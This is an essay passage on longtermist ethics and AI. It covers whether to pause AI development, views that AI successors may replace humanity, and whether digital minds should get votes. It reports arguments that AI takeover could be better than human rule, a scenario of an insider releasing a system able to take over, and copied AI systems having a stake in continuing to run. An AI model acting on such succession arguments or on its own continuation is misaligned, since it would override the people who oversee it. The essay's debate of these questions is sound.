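Someone who thinks that most of the good lives in the future depend on superintelligence will consider a permanent ban nearly as great a loss as extinction. This is an argument against the Sanders and Casar bill, but not a very strong one, because a ban that later generations can lift works as a delay. It doesn't apply to a pause of a few years.

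A better argument for moving quickly is that it could make the future safer. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He also expects carefully built systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. On this view, a careful company that stops building AI leaves decisions about it to less careful companies or authoritarian states.

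Suppose that a careful company's system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a rival's has a 20% chance. If both companies stopped for two years, safety research could reduce the risk to 5%. If only the careful one stopped, the rival would launch at once. Let p be the chance that the rival stops too. The risk after stopping is then

5% × p + 20% × (1 − p),

which is below 10% only if p is more than two thirds. If the future is very large, that is the whole calculation. Whether there could be a trillion future people or a thousand trillion makes no difference, because the same people are at risk whichever company launches.

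In Bostrom's model, the living have 40 years of life left and 1,400 to gain. On those figures, about one in twenty of them would die during the two years, which almost cancels out the benefit of the safer launch. They therefore need more assurance, and should stop only if they are about 95% sure that the rival will stop too. Counting future people changes the advice from going ahead to stopping when the chance that the rival stops is between 67% and 95%.

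Two people who care equally about the year 3000 can disagree completely about what to do now if one thinks the rival will probably stop and the other doesn't. The tools the July letter asks for would help, because companies and governments that can check on one another have less reason to fear being the only ones to stop. Karpf's worry about motives also applies, because a company in the lead has a financial reason to believe its rivals would never stop, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is right.

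The value of a pause also depends on what researchers would do with the extra time. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because systems then were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks present systems are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong and the risk stays at 10% however long the companies wait, then even a pause that everyone joins would do nothing for future generations, and some people alive now would die because of the delay.

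The two companies might create different futures even if both succeed. If the rival belonged to a dictatorship, its success might lead to Maya's life of poverty and obedience instead of Noor's comfortable one. That would strengthen the case for going ahead, but the case would also need evidence about how each company or government would use its power. Nobody has much of that evidence, and each of them is tempted to supply it about the other.

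### AI systems as successors

The arguments so far have assumed that future people are human. A 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its signatories expected the answer to be no, but some in the field disagree. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession", and Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

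If such minds count as our descendants, a world that contains only them still has future generations. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include them. UNESCO's declaration calls for the perpetuation of humankind, which presumably would not include them.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that this is a practical danger. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of welfare and don't care which species enjoys it. If AI systems can be conscious, they might feel more pleasure than we do for each unit of energy, and there could be far more of them. The sum would then be greatest if they received everything and we received nothing. Hendrycks says that a large fraction of the people who develop AI lean towards total utilitarianism, and that some of them might risk human extinction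 for the sake of an enormous number of happy AIs.

Hendrycks separates these utilitarians from accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence and energy use. One accelerationist, Guillaume Verdon, thinks staying attached to the human form for ever is "counter-productive". Hendrycks considers accelerationists less dangerous than utilitarians because accelerationist views sound callous and most people reject them at once, whereas utilitarianism sounds kind. He cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they think AIs will be morally better than us, and one in twenty because they think AIs will be better at surviving.

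Émile Torres makes a related criticism, quoted by Hendrycks, describing longtermism as a philosophy that might replace us with a "posthuman" species and fill the universe with happy people living in computer simulations. Torres also distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. A longtermist who promises to prevent human extinction may mean only the final kind. According to Hendrycks, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes used separate terms for threats to all Earth-originating intelligent life and threats to humans in particular. Anyone who speaks for the future of humanity should say which of the two they mean.

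Hendrycks is less convincing about what people at AI companies would do. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates. Much of the other evidence only shows who knows whom, through marriages, shared houses and ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he argues that they needn't endorse it to be dangerous. If the public voted to keep humans in control of society, a utilitarian who thinks AIs would make better decisions might still release a system able to take over, and accept some risk that humanity wouldn't survive.

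The best answer from those Hendrycks criticises is in a paper he attacks, Carl Shulman and Bostrom's "Sharing the World with Digital Minds". They consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, this is 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For humans, it could be nearly as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that a tiny share would be worth far more than all we have today. They therefore recommend aiming for a future that people with very different moral views could accept. Hendrycks replies that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. He may be right about some of them, but he doesn't show that they are likely to face that choice. The charge also doesn't fit Bostrom's recent work well, since his model of when to launch a superintelligence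 counts only people alive today.

Hendrycks quotes others who go further. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. This is the most extreme form of the argument for giving better judges more votes, and the companies choosing the judges would be choosing among their own products. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has written that a takeover by AI might be better than a takeover by humans, but Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not a democracy.

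Utilitarians can also reply that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, on which we should care about others in proportion to how closely connected we are to them. On this theory, we shouldn't let strangers replace humans, however happy the strangers are. But people often feel more closely connected to those of their own sex, race or nation, so the theory also has to explain which connections should count. That may be difficult to do without relying on impartiality.

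In the forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, an effective altruist nevertheless praises the essay as well informed and warns others in the movement to be ready to answer it. They can hardly dismiss the essay's point about democracy, since Caviola's participants didn't want as many happy people as possible and probably wouldn't want trillions of happy machines in place of their own grandchildren. The essayist's remedy is harder to accept. He wants the government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" within AI companies, which could mean testing employees' ethics. Rules about what anyone may release, whatever their philosophy, would prevent the same harm without such tests.

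### Digital minds in the vote

In the earlier example, eight billion living people had 320 billion years of life at stake in human survival, and 80 billion future people had 5,600 billion. Now suppose that humans either survive or die out and are replaced by ten trillion digital minds, each with a life as good as 70 human years. If never existing is a loss, the digital minds' guardian angels have 700,000 billion votes, and the living and future humans together have 5,920 billion. The digital minds win by 118 to 1. They would win even if there were only about 85 billion of them, or 850 million if each of their lives were a hundred times as good.

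Shulman and Bostrom's compromise changes the result. Suppose humans can live as well on 0.01% of the resources as they would have without digital minds, and that reserving this share for them means a billion fewer digital minds. The table gives the votes, in billions, for each pair of futures.

| Choice | If never existing is a loss | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only, or digital minds only | 5,920 to 700,000 | 320 to 0 |
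| Shared future, or digital minds only | 5,920 to 70 | 320 to 0 |
| Shared future, or humans only | 699,930 to 0 | 0 to 0 |

If contingent people have stakes, the shared future beats both of the others. The only digital minds with a reason to vote against it are the missing billion, who would not exist in it. So a total utilitarian who could choose freely among the three would keep humanity alive. But with more than about 850 trillion digital minds, the 0.01% left to us would support enough of them to outvote all the humans, and the vote would go against leaving us that share, though we might by then be able to live on a smaller one.

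If contingent people have no stake, the number of digital minds doesn't affect the vote. The living vote for their own survival, and no one votes against it. The procreation asymmetry gives the same result if the digital minds would be happy on balance. If they would be miserable, the angels representing them would vote against creating them. Either way, someone who accepts the asymmetry can't use the happiness of future machines to justify a risk to people alive now.

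The first row of the table raises a problem for Hendrycks's scenario. He calls it undemocratic for a company to override the public's vote to keep humans in control, but if possible minds deserve votes, the company could claim to be carrying out the result of a larger and fairer election. Arrhenius has a reply, since he allows some interests to trump others, and a person's interest in not being killed is surely one that does. That reply protects living people but not the 80 billion future humans, whose only claim is the same as the digital minds' and who would have far fewer votes.

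Digital minds that already exist when the decision is made would count among the living, and extinction or deletion could deprive them of something, whether or not it could deprive the unborn of anything. Hendrycks sees emerging evidence that AI models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, but no conclusive proof that they feel either. If they did, the all-affected principle would give them a say in decisions about their future, in proportion to their stakes.

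Giving conscious software a vote is difficult because software can be copied. Before an election, a company with enough computers could run a million copies of a conscious system overnight, far faster than parents could produce new voters, and each copy would have a stake in continuing to run. The living would need a rule about who may create new voters, and when. If possible minds also had votes, the company could claim votes for copies it had never run by describing how many it planned to make and how happy they would be.
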